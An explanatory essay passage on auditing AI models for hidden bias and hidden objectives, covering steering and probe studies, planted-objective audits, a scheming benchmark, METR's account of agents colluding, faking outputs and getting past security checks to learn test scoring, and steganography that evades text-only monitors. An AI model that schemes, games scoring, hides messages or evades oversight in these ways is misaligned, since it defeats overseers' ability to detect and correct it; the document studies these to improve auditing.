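Suppose a model had only two activations, and in three pairs the black-name file differed from the white-name file by (1, 2), (1, −2) and (1, 0). The average difference is (1, 0), because the first number changes consistently with race and the changes in the second, which depend on the particular names, cancel out. Adding this average to a white-name file at (100, 60) with a strength of 1 gives (101, 60), which is about what changing the name would do. A strength of 40 gives (140, 60), which may be unlike any file the model has processed.

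### The Bank of England study

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (May 2026), Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann applied this method to mortgages. Both work at the Bank of England but wrote in a personal capacity. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan and county, but one had a typically black name and the other a typically white name. They had Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 48 layers, answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

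The model approved 27.27% of applications with white names and 27.13% of those with black names. It approved only the white name in 12 pairs and only the black name in 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those counts imply a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points, which rules out a large gap on these applications. The model's confidence didn't differ significantly between the two groups either.

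The average difference between the model's activations for the files grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann describe this as the model amplifying race and then suppressing it. But activations in general can grow from layer to layer, and the difference was about 1% of their size both at layer 24, where it began to grow, and at layer 46, where it peaked. Between those layers, it may have grown no faster than the activations as a whole.

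The steering test used 32 applications with white names that the model had approved. Steering the model towards black names at a strength of 40 in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into denials. Steering in much earlier or later layers had little effect.

The effect ran in only one direction. Pushing approved files with black names towards white ones changed few decisions, and no push turned many denials into approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model's hidden bias is asymmetric. However, one would expect most of this if the push towards black names simply lowered the chance of approval. The opposite push would then raise that chance, which can't change the decision on a file the model has already approved, just as lowering it can't change a denial.

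Surprisingly, pushing denied files with black names towards white ones did not get them approved. Perhaps those applicants were too far from qualifying for any push to be enough. Comparing changes in the model's confidence, rather than changed decisions, would help to test this.

Two other models gave different results. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best when it pushed files with black names towards white names. In Llama-3.1-8B, it didn't reliably change decisions. At the layers where steering had an effect, Llama gave "A" and "B" a combined probability of less than half, although the prompt allowed no other answer, so steering had probably disrupted the model more generally.

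As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the procedure with pairs of two white names or two black names. The average differences were much smaller and changed far fewer decisions, which they take as evidence that race mattered, not just any change of name. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because differences between names from the same group tend to cancel out in an average, even if individual names have strong effects. Multiplying that smaller average by the same strength then makes a smaller change to the model's internals. A fairer placebo would scale the within-race difference, or a random one, to the same length as the difference between white and black names.

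A further experiment, which added the average difference from late layers at layer 24, has the same weakness. The difference from layer 46 changed all 32 decisions at a strength of only 10. The paper infers that the late difference carries real information about race rather than just noise. But the late difference was also much longer than layer 24's own, so adding it at the same strength changed the activations more.

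Tripathy and Buckmann also used a sparse autoencoder to try to find out what the difference consisted of. A sparse autoencoder is a program that redescribes activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature has a recognisable meaning. They searched four layers for features that varied with the race of the name, but none of those they found had a meaning related to race. Either the model spreads race across many features, or the dictionary, with about 16,000 entries, was too small.

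### Does the model use what it stores?

Tripathy and Buckmann argue that auditing outputs is not enough, because a model that looks fair may still hold an association that something else could activate. They suggest that regulators require developers to show that injecting such differences doesn't systematically change decisions.

Their best support comes from an experiment that left the activations alone. They had another model rewrite the underwriting instructions, in four separate runs, to find wording that would disadvantage applicants with black names without mentioning race. They then tested the best wording from each run on 500 new pairs:

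| What the instructions emphasised | Approved, white names | Approved, black names |
|---|---|---|
| "Social credibility", including the applicant's name | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| How well the name fits the location | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| "Professional pedigree" | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Whether the profile feels familiar | 19.6% | 17.8% |

The first two sets of instructions told the model to consider the name, so a gap is not so surprising. The third didn't mention names, yet the model approved twice as many applicants with white names. So passing an audit under one set of instructions doesn't guarantee fairness under another. But an auditor could find this gap by reading the decisions, so the result supports testing more prompts at least as much as it supports examining the model's internals.

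Karvonen and Marks provide more direct evidence that a model can use what it stores. They used a separate set of simple examples to find the directions in the activations that corresponded to race and sex, then set every file's activations along those directions to the midpoint between the groups. In realistic hiring prompts, where interview rates had differed by up to 12%, this usually reduced the gap to below 1% and always to below 2.5%. They only removed differences that were already there, so the effect can't be the result of pushing the activations to exaggerated values. The correction also reduced the bias linked to applicants' colleges, even though the examples had nothing to do with colleges. This suggests that the models were treating the colleges partly as a sign of race, which swapping colleges in a CV could not have shown.

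A sceptic could reply that a model may store information without using it. A recruiter who interviews someone will notice their race, and that alone doesn't show discrimination. In the mortgage study, the pushes ranged from five to 40 times the average natural difference, and the strongest was roughly 40% of the size of the activations themselves. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions, including ones that add an average difference, often move activations outside their normal range. In artificial examples, this switched on pathways that the network didn't otherwise use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had described a similar illusion, in which an intervention produces the expected output through a dormant pathway.

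An auditor can settle the matter by using only activations that the model produces naturally. The auditor runs the model on the white-name file but copies in the activations from its run on the matching black-name file. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying every activation in a layer has exactly the same effect as changing the input. The 22 changed decisions among the 1,500 mortgage pairs are therefore the whole natural effect of the name, and an auditor cannot find a larger one by examining the internals.

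An auditor could still use the internals to find that two effects cancel out. Tanyel and Ayvaz also show that if the auditor splits the difference into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part approximately add up to the total. Suppose changing the name lowers the log odds of approval by 0.02. If copying only the part along the race direction, at its natural size, lowers them by 0.50, the rest must raise them by about 0.48. The model would be using race while something else offset it, and the two effects might not cancel on a new prompt. If each part instead lowers the log odds by 0.01, the model stores race but barely uses it.

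It would also help to know whether the pairs with the largest internal differences had the largest changes in confidence. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, found a similar link in film recommendations. They gave five models conversations that hinted at the user's race, sex or age, and compared them with neutral versions. Where the hints changed the recommendations most, the size of the internal difference usually correlated with the size of the change, at up to 0.87. Hints that the user was white didn't significantly change any model's recommendations, and the correlation for those hints never exceeded 0.34.

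Without such tests, the mortgage study is good evidence that Gemma can be made to discriminate but only weak evidence that race affects its decisions in ordinary use.

Another approach is to look for an intermediate judgement that race might influence. Fuentes and Mueller built a direction for expertise from statements such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic" in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026). They found that mentioning a user's race or sex moved some models along this direction, even where the reading level of the answers hardly changed. Pushing Gemma-2-2B along it raised the share of job applicants the model accepted from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing the opposite way lowered the share to 24.8%. To complete the argument, they would need to show that the shift caused by race is large enough to change a hiring decision by itself.

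### Keeping the push within a normal range

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) describe an audit that avoids extreme pushes to a model's activations. "White-box" means the auditor can see inside the model. To test for gender bias, they take texts that express gender to different degrees and find the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to gender. They scale that direction so that −1 and 1 mark the ends of the range the model shows on such texts. They then remove explicit mentions of gender from each application, cancel any gender signal left in the activations, and add the direction in amounts from −1 to 1. The slope of a line through the resulting outputs measures the model's sensitivity to gender.

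They applied this to invented trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical diagnosis. In the last two, both steering and ordinary swaps found little bias, so the method doesn't raise an alarm everywhere. In credit scoring, the two sometimes disagreed. Cyberey and colleagues checked the disagreement by giving the applicants first names instead of stating their gender. The table shows how many points higher the predicted chance of bad credit was for men than for women:

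| Model | Stated gender | Steering | Names used almost only for one sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7 | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Fin-Llama3 | −1.1 | 3.7 | 1.8 |

In Llama and Fin-Llama3, a model adapted for finance, steering predicted a bias that did not appear when applications stated the gender but did appear when they included names. This is the most convincing result in favour of examining internals, because an ordinary test of outputs confirmed the prediction. Steering also changed the influence of other factors less than names did. The share of output variation due to factors such as credit history changed by at most 0.01 under steering, but by up to 0.07 when applications included names.

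The results for race are harder to interpret. Cyberey and colleagues derived their race direction from sentences in African American English and standard English, then tested whether models would convict a defendant on the basis of a single sentence of text. For Saul-7B, a legal model, changing the dialect raised the conviction rate by 2.9 points. Steering with this direction gave a score of 19.7, while steering with a direction derived from other texts gave 4.6. When the prompt stated the defendant's race, the model convicted black defendants 14.7 points less often than white ones.

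These figures can't all measure the same thing. The direction may represent a way of writing more than race itself, which would fit the earlier finding that models penalise the dialect but not the label.

The range from −1 to 1 is also typical only of the texts used to define it. Sentences full of gender stereotypes probably produce a stronger signal than a loan application that mentions the applicant's sex once, so steering within that range could still exaggerate the effect in ordinary applications. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that their scaling may not suit the applications in a real audit.

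### Finding hidden content with probes

An auditor can also use probes to look for content that a model has hidden in its output. In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026) trained Llama and Ministral models to take a short secret from the prompt and conceal it in ordinary-looking text. They argue that comparing the text with normal output doesn't reliably catch this, because any further training changes a model's writing somewhat, so they looked for the secret in the models' activations.

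They had each model write 1,000 texts, each with a different secret, and trained probes on activations from four layers. They did the same with the original models, which had read the secrets but had not been trained to hide them. The comparison is needed because a probe might recover part of a secret from any model that has just read it.

Probes that used information about how the secret was encoded usually identified 95% to 100% of its individual pieces in the last layer of the trained models, compared with about 60% in the original models. The gap was much smaller in earlier layers, so it emerged mainly near the point where the model produces its next word.

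Other probes, which tried to reconstruct the secret without knowing the encoding, also did better on most of the trained models, though less clearly on one version of Ministral. The advantage persisted when ordinary tasks made up a quarter of the training, as they might if someone wanted the altered model to remain useful. In one such case, the similarity between the real and reconstructed secrets rose from 0.18 to 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match.

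Westphal and colleagues then scrambled the secret so that nobody could recover it from the text. The probes that didn't rely on the encoding still separated trained models from the originals, except for the same version of Ministral. The probes that relied on the encoding succeeded in only three of eight cases.

This is good evidence that hiding content can leave traces inside a model even when the text shows no sign of it. But the trained models differed from the originals in more than one way. Comparing them with a model trained on the same prompts without hiding anything would show how much of the difference came from the extra training. The auditor also has to know what kind of secret to look for, and Westphal and colleagues accept that someone might train a model to evade such probes.

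In the loan experiment, the obvious place to use a probe would be the second step, when the model has only its own summary. If the probe can predict nationality from the activations more accurately than the applicant's finances would allow, the summary must have contained that information. Because the model would already have decoded the summary, the probe could expose a private code that an outside reader couldn't learn. However, nationality always matched the rewarded decision in that data, so the probe might detect only that the model was about to approve the loan.

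### A complete record without a key

Activations resemble the files that investigators obtained from staffing agencies in that nobody prepared them for an auditor and they contain information that the final text leaves out. They are harder to destroy selectively than the files, because anyone with the same model and input can produce them again.

The staff at Interplace chose "Mary" as a code word and needed their colleagues to understand it, so a memo or a witness could explain it. Training shapes a model's activations only for later layers to use, and no group of people agreed on what the activations mean. An auditor therefore has to work out their meaning from labelled examples, as with a probe, or from the effects of changing them, as with steering.

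What an auditor finds inside one model may not apply to another model, or to a later version of the same one. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that models spread information about race and ethnicity across many internal features, and that some models put more weight on geography, for example, and others on language or culture. Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained at one stage of a model's training works less well at another, so an auditor may need to build a new probe after every update.

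## Can these methods find an intention that nobody thought to test for?

A name-swap test needs a name to swap, and a probe needs applications labelled by race. An auditor looking for a hidden objective, meaning an aim that a model pursues without disclosing it, has nothing comparable to swap or label, because the aim is not recorded in the file. But the auditor can change the situation, because a model with a particular aim should behave differently when a decision no longer affects that aim, when the model has no chance to act on it, or when the file contains a fact that matters only to a model with that aim.

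### A paired test for a motive

Suppose an auditor suspects that a hiring model marks down candidates who might stop the company from using it. The auditor writes two versions of a CV. In one, the candidate replaced an AI screening tool with human recruiters at a previous job. In the other, the candidate replaced an outside agency with in-house recruiters. The auditor submits both for two jobs: head of recruitment, who would decide whether to keep the model, and warehouse manager, who would not. The invented interview rates are:

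| Job | Replaced an agency | Replaced an AI tool | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of recruitment | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Warehouse manager | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

A warehouse manager would have no say over the model, so the 5-point drop probably has another cause. Perhaps the model treats the project as a sign that the candidate dislikes technology. If the model has the suspected aim, the drop should be larger for the head of recruitment, and it is, by 15 points. With 400 runs of each version, the margin of error on that difference is about 10 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it.

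The extra drop could also have an innocent explanation, since a model that merely considers the project a bad decision might give it more weight when filling a recruitment job. The auditor can test this by removing the incentive, adding a note that the company will retire the model next month, whoever it hires. The extra drop should then disappear if the model was protecting its position, but remain if it just disapproves of the project. This test isn't conclusive, because the note might also make replacing AI tools look more sensible.

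Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that*, ran real tests of this kind. They asked Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to improve a fundraising email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model added a warning to the email in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the model never added a warning.

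That comparison shows what triggered the warnings but not why. The model might have been responding to the ethics of surveillance, the legal risk or the danger to investors. Removing the ethical content lowered the warning rate from 65% to 35%, about three times the effect of any other single change. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several possible reasons together. Replacing Myanmar with Sweden had no effect by itself but lowered the rate once some other reasons were gone. An auditor who changes one thing at a time can therefore miss a motive.

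The recipient also mattered. With the same facts in the files, the model gave a warning in 88% of emails to the board, 29% to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. A model concerned only about surveillance should have warned the regulator more often than that. Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake influenced the model. This is plausible, but changing the recipient also changes the kind of email, and the model may have learned what people normally write to landlords.

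Sometimes a series of tests doesn't rule out the rival explanations. Even after two groups had run experiments, commenters on *Why did my model do that* disagreed about whether confusion could fully explain why OpenAI's o3 model had deliberately done badly on a test.

### Varying goals, pressure and oversight

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) varied incentives and opportunities across 400 invented workplace tasks. It tested five models as agents that could use tools and edit files. Another model judged whether each agent had covertly pursued an aim of its own.

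Without an added goal or pressure, the judge found such behaviour in 22% to 32% of runs, depending on the model. Adding pressure, such as a threat to replace the agent if it failed, raised the rate by only 2 to 8.5 percentage points. Giving the agent a long-term goal, such as making sure the company kept using it, raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in the four models for which Ruan and colleagues report figures.

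The goal had the largest effect, but it is the least like a hidden objective because the researchers wrote it into the instructions. The results for monitoring are more useful to an auditor. When the instructions said that someone was watching the agent's actions but not its reasoning, covert behaviour rose by about five points in each of three models. The rise in any one model could be chance, but an auditor still shouldn't assume that a model with a hidden objective will behave better when told that someone is watching.

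These rates are weak evidence of how often models act covertly in ordinary use, because Ruan and colleagues kept a task only if at least one of four models had behaved covertly in it during development. Some of the 22% to 32% may also be false alarms. They report that the judge had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision and 100% recall against human labels, which is possible only if it labelled every run in the human-checked sample as covert. The check therefore doesn't show that the judge can recognise innocent behaviour.

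### Exercises with a planted aim

Researchers test whether auditors can discover an aim they weren't told about by planting one in a model. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high scores at the expense of the real task, then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Taylor and colleagues ran another exercise in 2025, in which auditors who could only send prompts and read the answers failed to identify models that were underperforming on purpose.

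A human team can't repeat an exercise once it knows the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and built 56 models for it to examine. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that showed it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, one of which also penalised confessions directly.

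The investigator chatted with a model, sometimes using an extra tool, and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any of the ten was right. The average success rates with some of the tools were:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI writes many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| The model writes many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| A second AI writes many openings that the model must use for its answers | 51.6% |
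| Transcripts from an automated safety tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The second tool in this table exposed a model that only praised Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the model wrote messages as a user, that user claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator needed this clue to know what to vary in a paired test, which compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. The investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, but rarely did so without the tool.

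The investigator often had the clue but missed its meaning. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. A tool that examined the model's activations pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Tools that examined the models' internals helped with some models, but on average they did worse than the best tools that used only text.

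A model's training mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and not directly penalised for confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, and on these no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

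Repeating an audit doesn't necessarily solve this. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of success, five runs would find the behaviour 89% of the time. But the investigator using ordinary chat found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, while in one group of models it found scepticism about AI regulation in only one of 16. At the lower rate, five runs would find the behaviour about 28% of the time.

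A stronger investigator would probably do better, but the exercise was easier than a real audit. Every model had something to find, so the results don't show how often the investigator would wrongly flag a harmless model. The investigator was also allowed ten guesses, and a real auditor would still have to work out which of them was right.

### Searching for influences a model does not mention

An auditor can also automate the search for things to vary. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for attributes that change a model's decision but do not appear among its stated reasons. Their work builds on Turpin and colleagues (2023), who showed that a model's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer.

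Their program sorts the applications into ten groups by similarity and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications, without seeing any decisions, and suggests attributes that might matter. For each attribute, it also writes instructions for making it more prominent in an application and for removing it. Another model then rejects attributes whose edits would also change something else. This check removed 42% of the suggestions.

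The program then makes both versions of many applications and compares the decisions with McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues also used in their hiring audit. It starts with a few hundred applications and adds more in stages. At each stage, it drops attributes that are unlikely to reach a clear result. It also drops any attribute that the model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

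Testing many attributes produces some false alarms by chance, just as counting every word in a set of files does. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 100 attributes, the new threshold is:

0.05 ÷ 100 = 0.0005

With this threshold, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, but the program misses weaker effects. Suppose changing an attribute alters 100 decisions, 65 in one direction and 35 in the other. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about four times in 1,000. That would be good evidence in a single planned test, but it would not pass the corrected threshold.

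Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. They found the race and sex effects that earlier researchers had reported, mostly in favour of women and minorities. They also found effects that few auditors would have thought to test for. Google's Gemma 3 27B had a loan approval rate 4.8 points higher when the application suggested good English, and 4.4 points higher when its tone was formal. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages.

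In the loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions at a rate 3.7 points higher than those from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as a serious problem in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. The Welsh and English teachers' loan summaries differed in much the same way.

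To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to favour or penalise certain attributes and keep this out of its reasoning. The program found 34 of these 40 secret biases. It missed the other six because it wrongly concluded that the model had cited the attribute, not because it had failed to suggest the attribute. The check therefore provides little evidence about whether the method can find biases that no person or machine would think to propose.

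The main limit is still that the method can miss an intention nobody thought to test for. Its suggestions come from 30 applications, so a model that responds to a rare phrase found in none of them could easily go undetected. The method also looks for influences on the model's decisions rather than its aims. It can show that a formal tone helps an applicant, but someone still has to work out whether the model favours that tone to achieve some aim.

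### Asking the model

Former employees explained most of the hiring codes, and the nearest equivalent for an AI model is to question the model itself. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, many readily described their hidden behaviour when asked. After the training they confessed far less often, especially if it had penalised confessions. A denial is therefore weak evidence unless the auditor knows that nothing in training rewarded it.

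Developers can also train models to disclose their own misbehaviour. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write a separate confession after each answer. They rewarded the confession for honesty and scored the answer separately, so a model that admitted cheating kept the reward it had gained by cheating. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

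A trainer can reliably reward an honest confession only if the truth is known, as it is when a model gets a factual question wrong. The truth isn't known for an aim that nobody has discovered, so training on known cases has to carry over to unknown ones. There is some evidence that it can. Li and colleagues trained models to admit mistakes on simple factual questions and found that the models also became more likely to admit planted hidden objectives. It is less clear whether this would work for an aim that developed during training, particularly if training had also rewarded concealing it.

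Confessions can be false, too. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered their models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. If 10 of 1,000 models had a hidden objective and nine of those confessed, but 5% of the other 990 falsely confessed, only nine of about 58 confessions would be true.

A sincere answer can also be wrong about the cause. Kimi K2.5 gave many reasons for its warnings to investors. Ethics was not the most frequent reason, but removing the ethical content had the largest effect. An auditor can still use a confession to help decide what to vary in a paired test.

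### Reading logs for a motive

Investigators can also look for a motive in what a model has already done, without guessing it first. The largest public example is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It examined the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

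OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks and meant them to work separately. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

The agents' own writing is part of the evidence. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scoring system and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive seemed to be understanding the scoring for about 60 and finding solutions or records for about 30. METR warns that these motives were hard to separate and that it did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

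The agents' actions are more convincing. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. If they had wanted only the answers, they could have stopped there. But they kept looking for information about the scoring for days, because they believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the answers, which OpenAI had not set it up to do.

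The records also contain signs that some agents were trying to help the group. Several ran experiments that would likely ruin their own attempts but give the others information. An agent concerned only with its own score would have little reason to do this. However, some of these agents thought they had already lost any chance of a good score, so they may have had little to lose. An OpenAI researcher also pointed out that training had sometimes taught agents to collaborate, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

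It is less certain whether the agents meant to deceive people. They often planned to mislead the scoring system and get past automated security checks, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they reasoned about hiding from humans. In one of the clearest cases, an agent wrote a harmless-sounding description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. METR could not rule out that its searches had missed stronger examples.

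The records were not fully reliable. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained outputs that agents had faked. All the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, but a better fake would have been harder to find. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity. Interplace's managers allegedly tried to have records erased before investigators came, whereas these agents could interfere with the record while they were producing it.

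Three people could not read all the material, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents involved. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious. METR saw no sign that Sol lied, but was not confident it could tell.

The investigators also couldn't test their explanation on the model responsible for about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it. With access, they could have given it the same impossible tasks and told some copies that nobody would check how they got their answers. If those copies had submitted the answers and stopped, the case for METR's explanation would have been much stronger.

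The agreed scope did not cover how the motive arose. In July, METR had proposed that investigators of such incidents try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR estimated that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months.

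## When can no examination of outputs find the signal?

METR could infer the agents' motives partly because the agents had written about them. A sender with a good enough code leaves no such statements to read. There is a precise condition under which no test of the text alone can find the code, however much text the auditor collects.

### The limit on tests of the text

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the search for hidden messages as a choice between two explanations: the text is ordinary, or it carries a message. He measures how far apart the explanations are with relative entropy:

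*D* = Σ *P*(text) × log₂ [*P*(text) / *Q*(text)]

Here *P* is the probability of a text when the sender hides nothing, *Q* is its probability when the sender hides a message, and the sum covers every possible text. *D* is zero if *P* and *Q* are identical and positive otherwise. Cachin calls a scheme perfectly secure if *D* is zero.

Suppose a model ordinarily writes "big" 70% of the time and "large" 30% of the time, but uses each word half the time when it hides a message. The relative entropy is

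0.7 × log₂(0.7 / 0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.5) ≈ 0.12

for each choice. One choice tells the auditor very little, but 100 choices tell a lot. If the auditor flags any batch of 100 with 62 or fewer uses of "big", about 5% of ordinary batches will set off a false alarm, and more than 99% of coded batches will be caught.

Now suppose the coded text also uses "big" 70% of the time and matches ordinary text in every other way. The same rule flags 5% of ordinary batches and 5% of coded ones, so a flag is no evidence of a code. Any other test that uses only the text has the same problem, because it is exactly as likely to flag coded text as ordinary text.

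If *D* is small but not zero, examining more texts makes the code easier to detect. Cachin shows that an auditor who never accuses an innocent sender must miss at least a fraction 2⁻ᴰ of the coded texts. When *D* is 0.01, that fraction is 99.3%. Over 1,000 independent texts, *D* adds up to 10, and the minimum chance of missing the code falls to about one in 1,000. A sender with a slightly imperfect code can therefore rely on this protection only by using the code sparingly.

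Perfectly secure schemes exist for generative models. *Minimum-Entropy Coupling Approximation Guarantees Beyond the Majorization Barrier* (2023) describes earlier experiments with the language model GPT-2 and the audio generator WaveRNN, and *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) discusses methods that preserve a model's original probabilities. People designed these schemes, which are far more sophisticated than the colder tone that emerged in the loan experiment. But a model with programming tools might be able to write a program that implements such a scheme instead of learning it during training.

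The guarantee is also limited because the hidden message has to match what the sender would plausibly write. Cachin points out that an encrypted message is perfectly secure if the prisoners normally exchange random bits, but that "no warden would allow the prisoners to use one-time pad encryption".

An auditor may also have information beyond the text, such as each applicant's nationality. If half the applicants are Welsh and half English, a model that normally uses "big" and "large" equally often could write "large" for every Welsh applicant and "big" for every English one. The summaries as a whole would look normal, but sorting them by nationality would expose the code. If a secret key changed which word meant "Welsh" from one summary to the next, sorting would not expose the code either. Even then, the message is useful only if it changes what the receiver does. Anwar and colleagues argue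 that this makes even a perfectly secure code detectable through the steganographic gap.

### No clean text to compare with

So far, we have assumed that the auditor knows what ordinary text looks like. The Paris judges had something close to this baseline, because they could compare Garnier's recruits with those of a hair-colouring campaign. Anwar and colleagues point out that getting such a baseline for a model's text is circular, because an auditor who wants to collect samples with no hidden signal must already be able to tell which samples have one. If a model has described English applicants coldly ever since its release, comparing this month's summaries with last month's will not reveal it.

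The auditor could use an earlier version of the model or a different model as the baseline. But models differ in style for many innocent reasons, so most differences would be false leads.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, give a good example of how a wrong baseline can mislead. They instructed a model to love pandas and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They had expected all numbers to be about equally common, but some were much more common than others, often ones with consecutive digits such as 123 and 678. An auditor might have suspected a code. Yet the same model produced the same peaks without the instruction about pandas.

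A swap test avoids this problem for the attribute the auditor swaps, because each version of an application serves as the baseline for the other.

### Traits that pass through meaningless numbers

The number lists come from research on subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. One model, the teacher, has some trait, such as a preference for owls. Researchers have it continue lists of numbers, discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, and train a second model, the student, on the remaining replies. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names owls more often than it did before this training.

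van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced the effect and tried it with politicians. They compared each student with a control student, which they trained on numbers from the same model without the special instruction. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student whose teacher favoured Trump named him in about 78%. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though more weakly than numbers. The effect was uneven: Ministral-8B barely responded, and some Qwen students named their teacher's animal less often than the control did.

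A simple classifier could hardly tell the panda-loving teacher's numbers from the control numbers. Its AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But the numbers can't be perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, which would require both sets to follow exactly the same probabilities. Students trained on them would then have turned out the same on average, and they didn't. The two sets must therefore differ in a way that this classifier couldn't use.

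*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) shows that part of the signal can be very simple. Lists of random numbers that matched the teacher's lists only in how often each number came first still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In OLMo models, the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt probably matters more.

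Cloud and colleagues found that transfer worked when teacher and student started as the same model, and their theory suggested this might be necessary. Tang and colleagues found that a shared starting model isn't necessary but makes a large difference. In their Pythia experiments, 97% of students with the same starting model as their teacher named the animal more readily than any control student, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different random starting points and were trained on their data in a different order, only 19% of students beat every control, and the median gain was 0.8 points, though a few students gained much more, up to 61 points.

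### Why there is no codebook

The trait can apparently pass to a student without any number standing for "owl". Zur and colleagues found that making a model more likely to write "owl" also made it more likely to write "087", and in 2025 they proposed that such links carry the trait. But Schrodi and colleagues later found that the trait still passed to students whose training used only tokens without such links.

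Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a better explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love owls pushes the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, whatever the teacher is writing about. As a side effect, this push slightly changes which numbers the teacher generates. Training adjusts the student to produce the same numbers, and a student that started as the same model can do this by acquiring a similar push, which makes it more likely to say "owl" when asked about animals.

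When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher's activations while it generated the numbers, the effect almost disappeared. Undoing the matching change in the trained student removed more than half of the preference. On this account, a shared starting model matters because the same trait would have different side effects on another model's numbers.

Training on these numbers moves the student in the teacher's direction without the student decoding anything. No number means "owl", so nobody could write a key to them like the one for Interplace's job orders.

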